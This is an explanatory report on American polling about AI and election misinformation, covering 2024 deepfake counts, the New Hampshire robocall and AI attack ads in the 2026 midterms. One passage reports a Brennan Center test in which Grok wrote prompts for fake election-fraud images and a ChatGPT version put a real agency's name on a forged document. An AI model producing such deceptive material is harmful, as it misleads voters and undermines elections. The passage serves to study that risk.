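Growing familiarity with AI is another reason to expect some increase in worry. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in summer 2023 to 48% in February 2026, although Pew shortened the question in between. In 2023, AP-NORC found that people who knew more about AI tools were 15 points more likely to expect them to increase misinformation. If 15% of adults moved from the less informed group to the more informed one and adopted its views, the overall figure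 would rise by 0.15 × 15, or about two points. This estimate is rough because the two pollsters measured familiarity differently, but a change of that size would be too small to detect in most polls.

### What the public and experts expected over 20 years

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reports 2024 survey results on how people expected AI to affect elections over the next 20 years. Half of the public expected a negative effect and 9% a positive one, compared with 61% and 11% of AI experts.

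The experts were much more optimistic than the public about almost everything to do with AI, with elections and news the main exceptions. Among the experts, 73% thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 56% expected it to be good for the country, compared with 17%. Pessimism about AI and elections therefore cannot come only from ignorance or dislike of the technology. The experts could still be wrong, since knowing how AI works does not make them experts on how voters behave.

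The 11-point gap between experts and the public may partly reflect uncertainty, because 23% of the public were not sure how AI would affect elections. Among members of the public who gave a view, about 65% expected harm.

Pew could show whether this forecast has changed by repeating its question on elections. It surveyed 5,119 adults about AI in February 2026, but the results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) do not include that question. It may be among the questions Pew held back. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact over the next 20 years, compared with 35% in 2024. But Pew asked about the impact on "the United States" in 2024 and on "society" in 2026, so this modest rise is uncertain.

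### How AI compares with other election fears

People can expect AI to spread misinformation and still consider other threats more serious. In January 2020, 35% of adults told Marist that misleading information was the biggest threat to safe and secure elections, more than chose any other answer. By March 2026, the share had fallen to 26%, behind voter fraud at 33% and just ahead of voter suppression at 24%. The 2026 poll's margin of error was 2.8 points. Even if the 2020 poll's margin was twice as large, the margin of error for the change would be about 6.3 points, less than the nine-point fall.

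Misleading information could have slipped in Marist's ranking while worry about it stayed level or even rose, because respondents could pick only one threat and another may have seemed more urgent. The ranking doesn't always track what people expect. The share naming voter fraud the biggest threat rose by nine points between the two polls, yet the share who thought fraud was likely went from 52% to 50%. Marist's question also covers misleading information of every kind, with or without AI.

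Questions with similar answer scales allow a better comparison of how much people worry, and Pew's 57% for AI fakes in 2024 can be compared with AP-NORC's results on foreign interference in this way. A few weeks before Pew's survey, AP-NORC found 40% extremely or very concerned about foreign governments influencing the news, and 36% about them tampering with voting systems or results. AI fakes seem to have been a bigger worry than foreign interference that year, though people answering Pew's question could also have had domestic culprits in mind.

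By 2026, pollsters were asking more about the conduct of American officials. AP-NORC found 46% extremely or very concerned that the federal government would tamper with the results of the midterms, a question it had not asked in 2024. Gallup went further and asked about six aspects of the elections. Gallup's *Democracy for All Project* (2026) surveyed 23,683 adults between April and June, with a margin of error of only one point. Maese and Jones (2026), in *Election Concerns Run High Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, report the share who were concerned "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about each of these:

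- political leaders pressuring election officials to change outcomes: 67%
- officials failing to handle, count or secure ballots properly: 57%
- voter intimidation near polling places: 52%
- someone confronting, following or recording them while they vote: 40%

The other two aspects were whether their own ballot would count and whether they had enough information to make good decisions. The concerns that Maese and Jones describe do not include AI, so the largest survey of election worries in 2026 has no figure to compare with Pew's 57%.

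Maese and Jones also warn that they cannot tell whether concern was higher than in past election years, because Gallup had no earlier results for these questions. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that no pollster has regularly surveyed views on election integrity, which is slightly too strong because Marist asked about voter fraud in 2018, 2020 and 2026. But trend data on election integrity are limited in general, and pollsters have had far less time to collect them on AI.

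### Use, experience and the first polls after the midterms

Two findings from October 2026 concern AI and the midterms but do not measure worry. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of 5,273 adults were using chatbots for election information, although about half of adults use them for something. Distrust may keep some people away, but many probably prefer a search engine. When AP-NORC asked where people first go to check election news, 37% chose an internet search and 4% a chatbot. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports the result of a Scripps News and Talker Research survey about voters' experience of AI in political advertising.

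Polls taken after the 2026 midterms could show whether people thought their fears had come true, but the early ones led with other subjects. Pew surveyed 10,247 adults from November 9 to 15 and found that 90% had heard about the election results (Matsa, 2026, *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*). States United's *What Americans think about elections, democracy, and the rule of law* (2026) includes a survey, conducted with YouGov, that asked 1,222 people whether they were confident that their vote would have counted as they intended.

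## Where does the worry come from, and have elections borne it out?

Many Americans were worried about AI and the 2024 election before much had happened to cause concern. For *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2023, almost five months before the New Hampshire robocall. They asked how concerned people were that "AI could be used to spread misinformation" during the election. In total, 83.4% were very concerned (44.6%) or somewhat concerned (38.8%), while 9.5% were not concerned at all and 7.1% didn't know.

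The research firm Dynata recruited respondents by quota, not at random, and the sample had too few people over 65 and college graduates. The 83.4% is therefore less reliable than a figure from a probability panel. The survey is more useful for comparing people who worried with those who didn't.

### Using AI tools and following AI news

About a third of the respondents had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, and they were about as likely to be concerned as everyone else. But people who followed AI news more often were more likely to be concerned.

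Yan and colleagues express this link as an odds ratio of 1.28 for each step on a seven-step scale, from never seeing AI news to seeing it several times an hour. The odds are the share of people who are concerned divided by the share who aren't. For the whole sample, they were 83.4 / 16.6, or about 5.0. Multiplying by 1.28 gives 6.4, which corresponds to 86.5% being concerned. Near the average, one step up the scale therefore goes with a rise of about three percentage points in the share who are concerned. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 1.46.

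The evidence that television matters in particular is weaker. People who got AI news from television had 1.47 times the odds of being concerned, and television was the only one of the seven sources with a statistically significant link. But the estimate for print was almost the same, at about 1.43, though less certain. Also, if the seven tests were independent, there would be a 30% probability of at least one significant result even if none of the sources mattered (1 − 0.95⁷).

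This correlation can't show that news coverage causes worry. People who are already worried may seek out more news about AI. People who care a lot about politics may watch more news and also worry more about elections. The analysis adjusted for age and education but not for political interest. The researchers also didn't examine what the news reports said. A stronger test would randomly assign people to see different coverage and then compare how worried they were.

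The researchers also counted "don't know" as not concerned, and those respondents make up 43% of the unconcerned group. People who never see AI news are probably more likely to answer "don't know", so part of the link between seeing AI news and being concerned may reflect whether people have an opinion at all.

The gap in AP-NORC's October 2023 poll between people more and less familiar with AI tools (66% to 51%) points the same way and is well outside its margin of error of about 8 points. "Familiar" probably means having heard or read about AI, not having used it. In the poll, 54% had heard or read little or nothing, and weighting the two groups by that split (0.46 × 66 + 0.54 × 51) gives the overall result of 58%. Only 30% had used a chatbot or image generator, and weighting by use would give about 56%.

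Both surveys suggest that worry is associated more with hearing about AI than with using it. The worry may still be reasonable, because trying a chatbot teaches people little about how campaigns use AI, and most would learn about that from the news.

### Doubts about other voters

People can also worry because they think other voters are easy to fool. In Elon University's April 2024 poll, 45% were not confident that they could detect faked photos themselves, but 69% were not confident that most voters could. The gap was similar for video (47% and 69%) and audio (52% and 70%). Communication researchers use the term "third-person effect" for the belief that media affect other people more than oneself.

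This belief may be correct. Some 42% were confident that they could spot a faked photo. If all of them were right and nobody else could do it, most voters would be unable to. But Elon didn't test anyone's ability, and Yan and colleagues cite research showing that people often can't tell AI-generated content from human-made content. Many of the 42% were probably overestimating themselves.

Rainie and Husser do not report whether the people who doubted other voters also expected AI to affect the outcome. The two groups look similar, since White, better-educated and better-off people were especially likely to give each answer. But these people also chose "not sure" less often, which may partly explain the similarity.

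### The New Hampshire robocall

In the best-known case of AI misuse in the 2024 election, New Hampshire voters received automated calls just before the state's January primary. The calls used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell voters to "save your vote" for the general election. Biden was not on the primary ballot, and his supporters were organising a write-in campaign.

According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known use of voice cloning on a significant scale to deter Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted commissioning it. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, fined the operative $6 million.

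The call probably had little effect. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024), an opinion piece, cites testimony from New Hampshire election officials that it had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. Some people may still have stayed home because of the call, but the high turnout makes a large effect unlikely. The case also showed that one person could attempt this kind of deception cheaply, and that the authorities could trace and punish it.

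### Counting AI fakes in 2024

After the election, researchers tried to find out how common such cases had been. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database on elections around the world. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

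Half of the cases, 39 of 78, involved no deceptive intent. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. A photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced material similar to that in the deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit, which found that "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. Cheap fakes are misleading media made without AI, such as a slowed-down video of Kamala Harris that made her seem to slur her words.

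Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had much more data. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, and the company had an interest in a reassuring result. Meta's figure is also a share of misinformation on all subjects, so AI's share of election misinformation alone could have been higher. In the News Literacy Project's count, AI fakes made up about an eighth of the total for AI fakes and cheap fakes.

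The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for cases that went viral. It confirmed just 16 in the British general election of summer 2024 and 11 in that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The institute's later analysis, quoted in the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, found far more in the United States, although it still called the volume "relatively moderate". The technology news site DIGIT lists bot farms posing as American voters among the US examples and reports that the researchers lacked evidence of a measurable effect on the result.

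CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports a broader count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation. The panel found 215 cases of deceptive election deepfakes in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country.

These figures differ so much partly because each project counted something different. None of them measured how many people saw or believed the fakes. A database of cases counts a robocall to thousands of homes the same as an obscure image that a hundred people saw. A few widely shared fakes could reach most voters, which may help explain why 55% of registered voters in an October 2024 poll said they had seen AI-generated false information about the election. MacKenzie reported that result in *Polling shows most voters say they’ve been exposed to AI misinformation*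 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that commissioned the poll. Some respondents had surely mistaken real or conventionally edited material for AI.

### What changed in 2026

By the 2026 midterms, AI-generated attack ads had become a normal part of campaigning. Some of the most prominent examples were in Texas. The Republican group Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign with a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). That ad was an obvious parody. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a more realistic ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which a fake Talarico read out social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. The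 ad had a small "AI-generated" label in the corner.

It is hard to say whether the second ad counts as misinformation, because the words were Talarico's but the performance was invented. Political consultants disagree about such cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, asked about realistic AI audio of a candidate reading a quote that had appeared only in print. If the ad disclosed the AI, 48% thought this was ethical and 40% thought it was unethical. Without disclosure, 76% called it unethical.

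Voters are stricter. In a survey of likely voters by the association's foundation, nearly all objected to faking an opponent's words, and Greenwood reports that 84% also found it unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. With disclosure, 80% still did. Even for AI-written fundraising emails and texts, 51% objected without disclosure and 46% with it. Some of the public's unease about AI in campaigns therefore has little to do with false information.

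Still, 57% of consultants in the AAPC survey used AI daily for work, up from 34% a year earlier, mostly for internal tasks. They also share the public's main worry. In both years, more than six in ten put deepfakes that deceive voters among their top three concerns.

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI fakes in the midterms comparable to those for 2024. The Brennan Center's August 2026 study examined what AI tools could do, not how often people had misused them. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioned the major chatbots. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

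The results for fake images were worse. The researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for producing false evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's Grok wrote them, and every image tool then produced some deceptive material from the prompts, often very convincing. One version of ChatGPT declined to forge a federal document but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". Another version of ChatGPT then removed the joke and put in the real department's name. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI images, including their own.

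### Did AI ads fool 43% of voters?

In an October 2026 poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. An earlier version of the story, *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), gave a slightly lower figure. Talker Research typically surveys online volunteers, and if it did so here, the poll has the weaknesses of an opt-in sample.

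Self-reports would be a problem even in a random sample. People who were completely fooled by a fake can't report it, so the true figure could be higher than 43%. It could also be lower, because people may mistake a genuine ad for an AI-made one, or say they were fooled when they had only hesitated for a few seconds. People who eventually realized an ad was fake may not have kept any false belief from it. The 43% is better evidence that many voters felt unsure about what they were seeing than that AI misled them about the candidates.

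### The case that worry outran the harm

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people misunderstand what limits misinformation. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap. The hard part is getting people to see and believe it. False claims mostly find an audience among partisans who already agree with them and don't need a realistic video to be convinced. People on the other side are hard to persuade however good the fake is. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

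The record of 2024 supports this argument, but it contradicts only some of the expectations in the polls. The 78% in Elon's poll thought AI abuses would likely affect the outcome, but researchers have found no evidence that they did. AP-NORC's respondents expected AI to increase the spread of false information. Many of them said "a little", which is hard to dispute. Marist's respondents expected AI content to spread misinformation about the 2026 elections, and they were almost certainly right, given the fake attack ads.

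The counts may miss fakes that nobody detected. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the WIRED database may be missing many entries, though a German Marshall Fund list was about the same size, with 133 entries. Someone would probably have noticed a fake that reached millions of people. Messages to small groups of voters in private chats could more easily have escaped notice, and they might affect the result of a close race.

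Precautions may also have worked. In the month before the 2024 election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Harris, Trump and their running mates, according to Clegg. Many of these were probably jokes, so the number doesn't measure how much deception Meta prevented. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion, to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If fear of the consequences kept deceptive fakes rare, the low counts of 2024 are a poor guide to elections in which people are less afraid.

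Campaigns had been wary of a backlash for using generative AI, but PolitiFact reported in June 2026 that this attitude seemed to be changing. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's own AI imagery was helping to normalise the practice. Meanwhile, Meta and X had dropped professional fact-checking.

The tools have improved as well. The Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, found more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk in its analysis of elections in 2025. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes the result of a Utah Valley University experiment. But the researchers showed people the videos, whereas a campaign has to get voters to watch them. Better tools make 2024 a weaker comparison, but they don't remove the obstacles that Kapoor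 and Narayanan describe.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

AI fakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is true. A politician can dismiss a real but embarrassing recording as AI-made, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) described people in September as assuming content was fake until someone proved otherwise. Counts of deepfakes can't capture this harm, because the doubted material is real.

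Warnings about deepfakes may add to public worry. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments in which some people received a warning about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think real videos were fake, and did not make them better at telling the two apart. The experiments measured reactions shortly after a warning, so they don't show whether years of news coverage have the same effect.

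*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true reports of a scandal misinformation. Politicians who did this gained support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic mostly failed when people had seen it on video. Realistic AI video was much less common at the time, so the tactic may now work better against video evidence.

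*Don’t Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, argues that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. The warning experiments make that plausible, but they measured belief in individual videos, not trust in elections.
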